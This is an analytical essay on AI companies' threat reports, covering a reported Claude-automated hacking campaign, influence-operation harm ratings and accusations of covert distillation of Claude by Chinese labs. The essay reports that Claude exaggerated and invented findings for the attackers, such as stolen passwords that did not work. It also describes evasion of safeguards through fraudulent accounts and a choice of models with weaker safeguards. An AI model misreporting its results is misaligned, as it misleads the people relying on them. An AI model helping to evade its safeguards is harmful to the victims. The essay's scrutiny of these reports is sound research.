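The attacks Anthropic reported very probably took place. Some critics called the report "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). But Anthropic could read the attackers' sessions, and it wrote that it had notified victims and authorities, who could have contradicted it. It also made the campaign look less impressive by disclosing that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting stolen passwords that did not work.

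Anthropic added some technical detail seven months later. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that the group ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and used 30 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. The new details fit the first account, but all three authors work for Anthropic, so independent confirmation would have to come from a victim, a government or a security firm whose own records show the same intrusions.

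### How much Claude did

At the peak of the campaign, the framework made thousands of requests, at a rate of several per second. Anthropic's shorter announcement first gave the rate as thousands per second, which the company later corrected. Even the lower rate is too fast for a person at a keyboard, so software must have sent the requests. But ordinary scanning tools also work faster than people, so speed alone is weak evidence of who made the important decisions.

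The two timed examples are more informative. In one, Anthropic estimated that Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and exploring the victim's network, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the plan. In the other, Claude worked through a database for two to six hours, while a person spent five to twenty minutes. In both, people account for at most about 14 percent of the total time, which fits Anthropic's overall figure.

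That figure leaves out the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part of the system and that people had done it (*China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). A percentage means little until the company defines the work it is counting. In an invented example, Claude works for 100 hours on a campaign, people supervise for 10 hours, and building the framework took them another 200. Claude's share is 91 percent without the building work and 32 percent with it. If the group reuses the framework for ten such campaigns, Claude's share rises to 77 percent with the building work included.

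Some of the dispute was over emphasis. Anthropic said in its announcement that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, and CyberScoop counted at least four points at which a person checked Claude's output. The two accounts are compatible, but Anthropic described the attack as "largely executed without human intervention". That was a generous description of a system that stopped for human approval before exploiting a flaw, using stolen passwords on further systems or removing data.

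In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), security researcher Dan Tentler asked why models should give attackers what they want 90 percent of the time when everyone else gets flattery and refusals. But Anthropic's figure measured Claude's share of the work, and much of that work could have failed. The broader doubt, that a model could chain so many steps together at all, has become harder to justify. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing similar frameworks used by criminals, spies and a lone activist. Those later cases make the 2025 account more plausible, though they don't show how much of the work Claude did in it.

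Ars Technica also questioned the value of so much automation when only a few of about 30 targets were compromised. Klein estimated that the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. If he is right, the group could tolerate many failures. But he did not explain how he reached the estimate, and Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, pointed out that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had accelerated compared with standard tools.

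### Who was behind GTG-1002

The full report gave no reasons for the attribution, but Klein gave several to CyberScoop. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would have wanted. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he could not disclose all the evidence.

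The overlap with known groups is probably the most important of these clues, but readers can assess it least because Anthropic named neither the groups nor the servers. The working hours would fit a private contractor as well as a ministry. Outsiders therefore have reasonable grounds to think the operators were Chinese, but have to trust Anthropic that the state sponsored them.

Companies have good reasons to hold back some evidence. If a company identifies a shared server, the group will abandon it. A partner may have supplied information on condition that it stays private, and some details could identify a victim. These reasons don't explain why the full report omitted clues as harmless as office hours, which Klein was willing to give to a reporter. A company can usually describe the type of evidence it has without revealing the details.

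Other critics doubted that Chinese state hackers would use Claude. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected them to build their own tool, and suggested that they had wanted Anthropic to notice them. Anthropic has since described suspected Russian spies and Iranian propaganda officials who used Claude despite the risk of discovery, so convenience may be enough to explain the choice.

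In September 2026, Anthropic referred to the November case as a "suspected state-sponsored campaign" and did not mention China in that passage. It also mentioned a previously reported "GTG-10002", which appears to be the same group's label with an extra zero. The change in wording may not reflect any change in the evidence, but other investigators copy these labels and grades into their own files, so a company should say whether it has revised an attribution.

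### Indicators of compromise

The most common complaint about the GTG-1002 report was that it contained no indicators of compromise. One security consultant quoted by The Stack rated it "90% Flex 10% Value". Another, who writes as djnn, listed what a defender would normally expect, including domain names, file fingerprints, the tools used and advice on protection. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

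Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This helps those organisations and the customers they protect, but not a small company outside the arrangement, and independent researchers still cannot test the claims.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected to the missing indicators, but he also said the attackers had used off-the-shelf tools that existing security products already detect. If so, the omission hurt defenders less than he implied. It did more to hinder verification, since someone with the addresses of the attackers' servers could have looked for the same traffic in other networks.

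In a change from its earlier practice, Anthropic included indicators such as internet addresses, domains, Telegram group identifiers and lists of fake accounts in its September 2026 report. Martin reported that security experts mostly praised the report, and singled out the indicators and detailed analysis as an advantage over OpenAI's reports.

Some of these indicators will stay useful much longer than others. GTG-20006, the group linked to Russian espionage, could rebuild its malware automatically, so the fingerprint of any one file may be useless within days. The group's methods are harder to replace, so a hotel Wi-Fi provider can watch for unexpected changes to the records that direct guests to websites, whichever malware the group uses. In the case of the French advertising agency LKM, Anthropic published a technical identifier that tied about 70 supposedly independent news sites to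 one hosting account. Researchers can use it to look for sites that Anthropic missed.

AI companies can also publish indicators that security firms rarely have. For the fake-news operation in Bangladesh, Anthropic listed the operator's scripts and the fixed format of their output. A bank could do little with these, but another AI company could search its own logs for the same pattern. Easterly had asked for similar evidence about GTG-1002, including prompts, code samples and failures.

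Security firms have the opposite problem, because they can see an intrusion but not the prompts behind it. In October 2025, a month before the GTG-1002 report, Volexity published a report, with indicators, on a suspected Chinese group it calls UTA0388. According to The Stack, Volexity was highly confident that the group used language models. It inferred this from nonsensical decisions and from the pace and variety of the campaigns, but acknowledged that no single clue was conclusive. The best report on an AI-assisted attack would combine both kinds of evidence, which requires an AI company and a security firm to work on the same case.

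### Long reports and short ones

OpenAI mostly writes shorter case studies. Most cases in its February 2026 collection are three or four pages long. Its October 2026 report covers one Russian and one Iranian operation and has separate headings for the actor and the impact of each, which makes it harder to present good evidence of what an operation did as evidence of who ran it.

OpenAI also sometimes publishes possible connections that it could not establish. In its June 2026 account of a Chinese campaign against American data centres and tariffs, OpenAI noted that one X account had posted images of the Philippine president that an earlier covert operation had also used. It called this overlap "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection". Another investigator may have the missing evidence and can now pursue the link, knowing that it is unconfirmed.

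Google uses a third format. Its AI Threat Tracker, which began in November 2025, covers both misuse of the Gemini models and AI-related malware that Google's analysts have found elsewhere. Readers get a broader view of how attackers use AI, but usually less detail about any one operation.

A report's length is a poor guide to how well it supports its accusations. The GTG-1002 report was 13 pages long and described each phase of the attack, but gave no reason for blaming China. One extra paragraph on attribution would have helped more than several pages on Claude's abilities. A good report separates what the company saw in its own logs, what others supplied and what the company inferred, and ties any confidence grade to a specific claim.

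### The missing totals

None of these formats shows how much misuse there is. Anthropic wrote that the cases in its September 2026 report were the most notable and novel activity it had found and "aren't typical misuse." Choosing examples this way is sensible for informing defenders, but it means the reports would probably grow more alarming each year even if ordinary misuse stayed the same, since a company that looks for novelty will always pick something new.

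OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The figure counts only the operations OpenAI disclosed, and it could have found or missed many more. When OpenAI had published only its first collection of influence cases, Georgetown University researcher Josh Goldstein warned in GZERO Media's *Generative influence* against reading too much into such reports.

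Guru and colleagues came closest to a broad sample by analysing 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69 percent used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5 percent used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network. An operation like GTG-1002 was therefore unusual even among known attackers.

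Guru and colleagues rated 33 percent of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the period and 56 percent in the second. They acknowledged that better detection might explain part of the increase. Their selection may also have affected the figures, because they picked accounts with enough detail to classify, and attackers who do more leave more detail. The increase is some evidence that attackers were using Claude for more dangerous work, but it doesn't measure how quickly the total number of attackers grew.

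More useful figures would include the number of investigations opened, the number that confirmed an operation, the share published and the time from an account's first misuse to its ban. Companies could report these without identifying anyone. They could also say how often they learned of an operation only from outsiders, which would give some idea of what their own systems miss.

Two companies could estimate the total number of operations, including those neither has found, with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one company finds 40 operations, another finds 30, and 6 are on both lists. The second company has found 6 of the first company's 40, or 15 percent. If it has also found 15 percent of all operations, its 30 imply a total of about 200. The estimate would be too low if the companies often share leads, which inflates the overlap, and too high if many operators use only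 one company's model. But even a rough range would be better than a list of the most interesting cases.

David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, worries that criticism will make companies publish less. According to Martin, Agranovich said on social media that the public knew of the misuse in Anthropic's report only because Anthropic had investigated it, and that companies would stop sharing without incentives or a legal requirement. This is a fair warning about headlines that treat disclosure as proof that a product is uniquely unsafe. The problem would shrink if every company regularly published totals, because a company that reported many cases would no longer look worse than one that had not investigated.

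### How companies grade harm

For hacking, Anthropic tries to measure "uplift", which it defines as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it, considering speed, scale and depth. This is the right comparison, but investigators have to estimate what the same people would have achieved with ordinary tools. The most natural basis for that estimate is the group's earlier campaigns, if someone has recorded them.

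Anthropic also gives attackers a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of ratings for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. Guru and colleagues explain that they add the ratings because multiplying them would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. GTG-1002 scored 100, against an average of 46.8. Because the score includes potential harm, it indicates how much an attacker concerned Anthropic, and a group with a handful of successful intrusions can reach the maximum.

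For influence operations, both companies use the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. It grades an operation by how far its content has spread beyond where the operators first posted it.

| Category | How far the content spread | Example and the company's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms | LKM's fake news sites (Anthropic) |
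| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Iranian state propaganda bodies (Anthropic) |
| 4 | Mainstream media | Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic (Anthropic) |
| 5 | Amplification by celebrities or other prominent people | Russian campaign in Latin America (OpenAI) |
| 6 | A policy response, violence or other concrete action | |

Most operations score low. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* reported that none of the five operations OpenAI exposed in May 2024 rated above a 2. Nimmo told KQED at the time that AI could increase the volume of propaganda and improve its translation, but did not solve the main problem of reaching people in a credible way.

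The scale is easy to understand, but companies do not always apply it consistently. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category 3 because matching videos appeared on three platforms, although it found no evidence that they had reached anyone beyond those channels. It put LKM's network in Category 2 because it found no sign of spread beyond the network's own activity. By that reasoning, the Bangladeshi case should probably have been a 2.

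A high rating can also reflect ownership of an outlet more than persuasion. The Central African operation earned its 4 largely through daily broadcasts on Radio Lengo Songo. The Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded the station in 2017, so the operators already controlled their main outlet. People could hear the broadcasts, but the rating does not measure how many listened or whether the broadcasts changed anyone's mind.

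### The Latin American campaign

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI gave its first Category 5 rating to an operation it called "Dark Clark". The operation mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and also interfered in the politics of Argentina and Bolivia. Its operators were in Russia and worked through the Social Research Center, a supposed research platform on relations between India and Latin America. They appeared to run it through an invented woman called Mia Clark.

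OpenAI mostly saw the operators' progress reports to their superiors, and in most cases did not see the operators use ChatGPT to make the propaganda itself. Much of the evidence about the campaign's success therefore came from the operators' boasts. Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's warning that such claims "cannot be taken at face value", because the operators had also taken credit for events they had nothing to do with.

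OpenAI had to look for traces elsewhere. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they had sent Peruvian schools an email that appeared to come from Lima's education authority. It told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles hold responsible for massacres. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

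Similar evidence appeared in other countries. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a TikTok video that a fact-checking outlet had examined in March. The video falsely accused Ecuador's government of recruiting citizens to fight for Ukraine. During protests in Bolivia in May, the group released a fake recording of a supposed state water company employee saying the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied the claim.

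A press report or a denial proves that a false story circulated, but an operator could read about someone else's hoax and add it to his own report. According to Antoniuk, the operators had ChatGPT write fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings, and some of this material later appeared online. A script in OpenAI's logs that predates the public recording is much better evidence than a boast written afterwards. Investigators should give a claimed success no weight in the rating until they have matched it to material logged before the hoax appeared.

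Even with a match, it is hard to say how much difference the campaign made. Bolivians were already protesting, and the Peruvian hoax exploited an old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians. The Category 5 rating is defensible as a measure of spread, but it doesn't measure how far opinion moved. The operators could also cite the rating in their next request for funding.

OpenAI was more cautious about the sponsor. It named no Russian agency, though it noted that the operators asked ChatGPT far more about Politology, a successor to the Wagner Group's influence network, than about any other Russian organisation. In the Central African case, Anthropic concluded that its operator was Politology's local media coordinator. Anthropic called the operation state-directed because Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service reportedly took over Politology in late 2023. OpenAI was right to claim less, because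 frequent questions about an organisation are weaker evidence of its involvement than an operator's job there.

Such caution can disappear when others retell the story. The summary of Dubrovsky's *The Kremlin's "Dark Clark"*, a Russian-language article from Radio Svoboda, attributes the campaign to Russia's special services, which OpenAI had not done. Companies cannot control what journalists write, but they can state the limits of an attribution in a report's opening summary, where hurried readers will see them.

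OpenAI gave the Iranian operation in the same report two ratings on the scale. The operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles with about a dozen outlets, which earned a 4. Their social media comments attracted little attention and earned a 2. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but few of them may have read the articles. Another article appeared in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where staff do not review posts before publication. Publishing there is a much smaller achievement than having an article accepted by an editor, although both might count towards the total. Even so, OpenAI has found operations that get into real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts.

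### Which governments appear

Threat reports cover only the operations that a company detected and then chose to publish. Both steps can distort the picture of who is responsible. Suppose two governments each run 100 covert operations on the same model. The company detects 40 of the first government's operations, partly because its users have to evade a regional ban, and only 10 of the second's. If the company then publishes 20 of the first government's operations and 2 of the second's, readers may conclude that the first government is ten times as active.

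In *A Tale of Two Cybers* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay found a related bias in reporting by commercial security firms. They compiled a dataset of public threat reports from firms and independent research centres, and traced the reporting on three operations against civil society. Firms concentrated on sophisticated threats to prominent victims and neglected attacks on civil society groups, which can seldom afford expensive protection. The researchers argue that commercial reporting serves as both advertising and intelligence, and that scholars who rely on it get a distorted view of cyber conflict.

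AI companies should be less prone to this bias. They find operations through the attacker's account, so it matters less whether the victim can pay for an investigation. Anthropic's September 2026 report, for example, describes surveillance of dissidents and a database of a political movement's supporters. But AI companies have other reasons to notice some operations more than others. Their partners supply leads about the groups those partners already follow, and users in China, Russia or Iran have usually broken a rule just by opening an account.

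The reports cover more than America's adversaries. Anthropic traced its nine influence cases to Russia, Iran, Turkey, the Gulf, South Asia, Africa and Europe. One involved officials of the United Arab Emirates, a US partner. In the Malaysian case, someone using the Turkish company's platform asked for a million artificial views for the sitting Malaysian prime minister. OpenAI had named the Israeli firm Stoic two years earlier and, according to KQED, also found that Stoic's network had targeted elections in India.

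Who gets blamed still differs between countries. The French, Turkish and Israeli cases centred on private companies, with the client unknown or the link to a government unproven. In the Russian and Iranian cases, Anthropic often identified state institutions. Those governments may simply do more of the work themselves, but the result is that allied governments seldom appear as sponsors. Press coverage can widen this difference. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* introduced the September report as covering cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen.

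Anthropic's list of origins does not include the United States. Perhaps American agencies do not run covert influence campaigns through commercial chatbots, or they do so without being caught. They may also use a model under a government contract with its own terms, so the company would not count the activity as misuse. Or a company might find such an operation and decide not to publish it. Readers cannot tell from the published cases which of these explanations apply.

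A company could answer part of the question without revealing an operation by saying whether its rules on covert influence apply to every government, including its own, and whether it has ever banned accounts that it linked to an American or allied agency. Researchers could also repeat the 2021 study with AI companies' reports. They could record the operator's country, the target and the named sponsor in each case, then compare these with cases that journalists and universities found independently.

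A company's interests can also affect which findings it treats as important. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no meaningful spread of the Chinese campaign against American data centres, but still considered the campaign significant because it showed foreign operators testing arguments against AI infrastructure, on which OpenAI's business depends.

### Naming people

AI companies usually have less reason to name a person than an organisation. The public needs to know that LKM ran a network of fake newsrooms, partly so that other clients and platforms can avoid it. Naming a junior employee would rarely help anyone defend themselves. If the AI company names the wrong person, that person may lose their job or face threats without a hearing where they can see the evidence.

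Anthropic generally avoids full names but often describes the people involved. An online alias such as "JackPoterz" is useful to investigators, who can search for it elsewhere. A job title can be almost as revealing as a name. Few people fit the description "a former Sputnik Moldova editor-in-chief", which Anthropic used in its account of Russian state media. Anthropic's details about the two students in GTG-10007, such as one student's past internship and job search, helped to show the group's links with China's security industry. Those details might also allow classmates or employers to identify the students, although Anthropic had not established whether the students worked for the state. Describing them as "computing students with industry experience" would have made nearly the same point.

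The case for describing senior officials who direct an operation in their official role is stronger. Anthropic linked one of the Iranian cases to a director-level official at the Bina Cultural Observatory, and that person's position was part of the evidence that the institution was responsible.

A report can also harm people whom the operators deceived. The Social Research Center's staff in Latin America apparently did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI had good reason to name the centre, because the centre was still presenting itself as genuine, but anyone who lists it on a résumé may now look like a propagandist. OpenAI reduced that risk by stating that the staff had acted in good faith. In the Burke Institute case, a woman listed as an author did not learn that the institute was using her name until Fortune (2026) contacted her. An AI company that finds a real person's name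 on a front organisation should try to reach that person before it publishes, to warn them and to check whether they were involved.

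## When the company gains from its own finding

A company sometimes profits when people believe its findings. The findings may still be true, but the commercial interest can influence what the company looks for, which cases it publishes, when it publishes them and how strongly it words them.

Readers can allow for the company's interest in its own finding by asking whether the evidence would persuade someone with the opposite interest. The evidence passes this test if an expert working for the accused would have to explain it and could not simply point to the accuser's motive. The accused company need not agree, since accused companies seldom confess.

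In 2026, Anthropic accused Chinese competitors of copying Claude, and OpenAI accused Chinese operators of campaigning against American data centres. Both companies had a lot to gain, and both published much better evidence for some of their claims than for others.

### Three rounds of accusations

Anthropic distils its own models, training smaller, cheaper versions on their outputs. It calls distillation illicit when another company does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission.

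Anthropic published the first round of findings on February 23, 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It counted more than 16 million exchanges between Claude and three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

On June 10, ahead of a hearing on AI, Anthropic wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the leading Republican and Democrat on the US Senate Banking Committee. It accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities through more than 28.8 million exchanges on almost 25,000 accounts, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that White House officials also received the accusation. Anthropic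 had not previously blamed a large Chinese conglomerate.

In its September threat report, Anthropic added Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime to the four companies it had already accused.

| Company | February post (no dates given) | June letter | September report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | 28.8 million, April 22 to June 5 | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | | 23 million, May to July |
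| DeepSeek | 150,000 | | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | | No count |
| Zhipu | | | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | | | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | | | No count |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, and Alibaba accounts for four fifths of them. Anthropic gave no count for SenseTime or MiniMax. It said SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and it accused MiniMax of secretly running its own reseller.

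### Why the Alibaba figures differ

Adding the two Alibaba totals would count May and the first days of June twice. The June letter's total averages 640,000 exchanges a day over 45 days, and the September total averages about 1.6 million a day over 92 days.

If the June figure included everything Alibaba had done by June 5, at least 122 million exchanges took place in the following eight weeks, or about 2.2 million a day. That is possible, since Anthropic put the peak at nearly 3 million a day, but it would mean that most of the campaign happened after Anthropic had detected it. Alternatively, Anthropic may have gone back to its logs and attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba, which would be less embarrassing. Anthropic did not say which explanation is right.

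The numbers of accounts are harder to reconcile. In June, Anthropic counted almost 25,000. In September, it described one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and a second of unstated size. It also reported more than 3,500 accounts in use at the peak. The second pool could contain the missing 20,000. But some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so they probably belonged to a reseller that served several companies.

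Anthropic had described such a reseller in February, one that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. If investigators count every account that a lab's requests passed through, they will count the same accounts against several labs, along with accounts that mostly served students and programmers. The number of exchanges is a better measure of what a lab did.

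Even the number of exchanges does not measure how much training data a lab obtained. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek used some exchanges to answer their own customers' questions, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba's staff also used Claude for ordinary engineering work, and Anthropic did not say whether its total for Alibaba excludes that work. All of this broke Anthropic's rules, but the exchanges did not amount to 190 million stolen training examples.

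### What ties the traffic to a company

In February, Anthropic gave brief reasons for each attribution, which is more than it did when it accused China over the GTG-1002 hacking campaign. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times, and Anthropic used request metadata to trace some of the activity to particular researchers at the company. Metadata also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

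A hoax is very unlikely, because someone who wanted to frame Moonshot would have had to send millions of plausible requests in the names of its staff. Anthropic could more plausibly have blamed a lab for the work of a data vendor that collected Claude's answers on its own initiative and sold them to several buyers. Anthropic described such purchases in the SenseTime case. Its evidence about individual employees makes this explanation less likely for DeepSeek and Moonshot. The evidence about MiniMax's timing is weaker, because a vendor would also want answers from the newest model.

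An expert working for one of these companies could ask Anthropic for a lot of missing information. Anthropic did not publish any of the technical information that matched employees, or say how many employees it matched. It also left out the dates of the February campaigns, the accounts, the internet addresses and the names of the resellers. In September it listed indicators for other cases, such as the network of fake dating apps, but none for the seven distillation cases. It stated high confidence in its attributions, but it mostly described what the labs had done and said little about how it had identified them.

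At the end of the February post, Anthropic wrote that it was publishing to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome, but the post only described that evidence. The need to protect its methods may explain some of what Anthropic left out, but not all. Anthropic said that MiniMax ran its reseller through a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax, and that the reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. If Anthropic had named the shell company, journalists could have checked the company registers, and the reseller's customers would have known who might be keeping their conversations.

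Other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms corroborated some of Anthropic's February cases. This is valuable independent evidence because those companies have separate logs. But if those companies were OpenAI or Google, they also compete with Chinese labs and so would share Anthropic's interest in the finding.

The same caution applies to an advisory that the National Security Agency and two other US agencies issued on September 8. The agencies named six Chinese companies, five of which are also on Anthropic's list. This overlap is weaker corroboration than it seems, because AI companies pass their findings to the government and the agencies may have relied on those findings.

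Some of Anthropic's statements went against its own interest, which makes them easier to believe. It admitted that labs had got past its defences in enormous volumes. It also wrote that Zhipu's employees gave up on Claude Fable, its best generally available model, and switched to an older Claude model because they thought the older model's safeguards were weaker. But Anthropic also promoted Fable in that passage, and it criticised a competitor by adding that Zhipu had also switched to another American lab's leading model for the same reason. It did not quote the employees, so readers can't tell how clearly they gave that reason.

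### From copying to export controls

Anthropic wants the United States to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China. A common objection is that Chinese labs have improved quickly despite the restrictions. In February, Anthropic replied that these improvements depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that distillation on this scale also requires advanced chips. It concluded that its findings strengthened the case for export controls.

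This conclusion goes well beyond what an AI company can see in its logs, which is that a lab asked for and received certain answers. To find out how much those answers improved the lab's model, someone would have to train a version without them and compare the two, or obtain the lab's internal test results. In September, Anthropic wrote that in its own research, distillation had brought significant improvements with fewer exchanges than the labs had collected. That makes a large effect plausible, but it does not measure the effect on any Chinese model. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* noted that the published figures do not show how much distillation contributes to China's AI industry as a whole.

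The argument is also very hard to disprove, because it can be read as fitting either outcome. If Chinese labs fall behind, that is taken as a sign that export controls work, and if they catch up, that is taken as a sign that they copied. Anthropic could make the claim testable by saying in advance which abilities it expects a distilled model to have and which to lack.

Anthropic's Jacob Klein has spoken openly about the commercial harm of unauthorised distillation, telling Bloomberg that it lets competitors shorten their research and charge lower prices, according to the Taiwanese news article *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). Still, alarm in Washington does not always help Anthropic. Two days after Anthropic wrote to the senators, the Commerce Department restricted the company's newest models over fears that Chinese military intelligence might use them, and Anthropic shut off access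 worldwide. AsiaOne did not report that the letter caused the restrictions, but the episode shows that a company cannot control how officials respond to this kind of warning.

Officials can also make an accusation stronger than the evidence allows. On July 22, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Moonshot had just released a much-admired model, Kimi K3. Several AI experts called the accusations political or reckless and pointed to the lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

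Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, jokingly replied that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in a record 15 days, since Fable had become public on July 1 and Kimi K3 had followed on July 15. This is a good but not decisive answer to the claim that Moonshot built K3 on Fable. Fable had also been available briefly in June, before Anthropic shut off access, and a lab can add another model's answers late in training. His reply also doesn't rule out that Moonshot had used older Claude models.

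In its own September report, Anthropic wrote that Moonshot had sent the vast majority of its relayed requests to those older models, the less powerful Opus line. It described only Zhipu as targeting Fable. This evidence supported the general accusation against Moonshot but not the most striking part of Kratsios's claim, and Anthropic did not point out the difference.

### The replies and the double standard

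The accused companies have said very little. None of the three labs had responded to the February accusations when TechInformed reported them. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters in June. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that it also did not answer the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. In September, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not reply to an enquiry sent outside office hours.

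Silence is weak evidence of guilt, because lawyers often recommend it whether or not an accusation is true. It is slightly better evidence when the company has a strong reason to speak. Anthropic's claim that Moonshot had passed customers' requests to Claude could have driven away Moonshot's customers, and a simple denial would have been easy if the claim was false.

The Chinese government has said much more. In July it rejected the claims against Moonshot and insisted that China's AI industry had made its progress independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). On September 9, the day before Anthropic's report, the commerce ministry called the allegations in the US agencies' advisory groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI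 distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard. It had said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

Critics can have interests too. In June, Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, told the Global Times that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" from those behind it. Anthropic accused SenseTime three months later.

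The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Klein agrees that Anthropic does it, but the dispute is mainly about permission. 林 points out that DeepSeek's terms for its R1 model expressly allow others to use it for distillation, so an American start-up that distils R1 has DeepSeek's consent. Anthropic does not sell Claude to Chinese companies. There would be a double standard only if an American company had used false identities to reach a Chinese model after its owner had refused access, and American officials saw nothing wrong with it.

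Fraud would be wrong whatever the buyer wanted the model for. Anthropic wrote that resellers open accounts with false identities and stolen cards, and use credentials stolen from other customers. A lab that bought cheap access from a reseller probably realised that it was evading Anthropic's ban, but might not have known that the reseller was using someone else's credit card. Anthropic's description of Alibaba's first pool of accounts mentions disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, which suggest an effort to hide but are not theft.

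"Theft" is also a poor word for the copying itself. The experts Shen quoted argued that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, so taking it cannot be theft of intellectual property. Breach of contract is a better description, as is fraud where the evidence supports it. Lichtenberg (2026) described the accusations as part of a long debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice. In July, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, defended distillation as a way of learning but thought that people who break contracts or violate privacy should be held accountable.

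Every company Anthropic has named for illicit distillation is Chinese, although its definition of the practice would apply equally to an American lab. American companies can sign up for accounts openly, so they may have less reason to build covert networks.

### Customers who thought they were using Kimi

In its September report, Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude. It says Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Moonshot allegedly showed customers Claude's answers as if they came from its own model, Kimi, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with selected customers who used its models through certain programming tools. Anthropic says Xiaomi instead answered customers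 with its own model, saved the conversations and later ran them through Claude.

This accusation makes Claude look good and gives customers of two competitors a reason to leave, so it deserves careful checking. About 30,000 requests were relayed a day, but 林 notes that the importance of relaying depends on its share of the whole service, which is unknown, so the accusation doesn't show that Kimi is merely Claude under another name.

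Anthropic should have addressed an alternative explanation. The same report describes criminals who sold access to "Claude" and secretly used a different model. A dishonest intermediary could do the reverse by selling access to Kimi and answering with Claude through stolen accounts that cost it nothing. Anthropic presumably ruled this out, because it described how Moonshot processed the saved exchanges for training. But it did not explain how it knew the requests had passed through Moonshot's own systems.

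Moonshot's customers, who have no reason to favour Anthropic, could provide unusually good evidence on this. If a customer kept a copy of a request to Kimi, and Anthropic's logs contain the same text at the same moment, the match would be very hard to explain away.

Chinese readers have their own interest in this accusation. Caixin, a leading Chinese business publication, put the alleged leak of Chinese users' data in its headline, *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). A Chinese company that gave documents to Kimi or DeepSeek needs to know whether those documents went to an American competitor, even if it considers Anthropic's complaints about distillation hypocritical.

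### What Anthropic may do with other people's secrets

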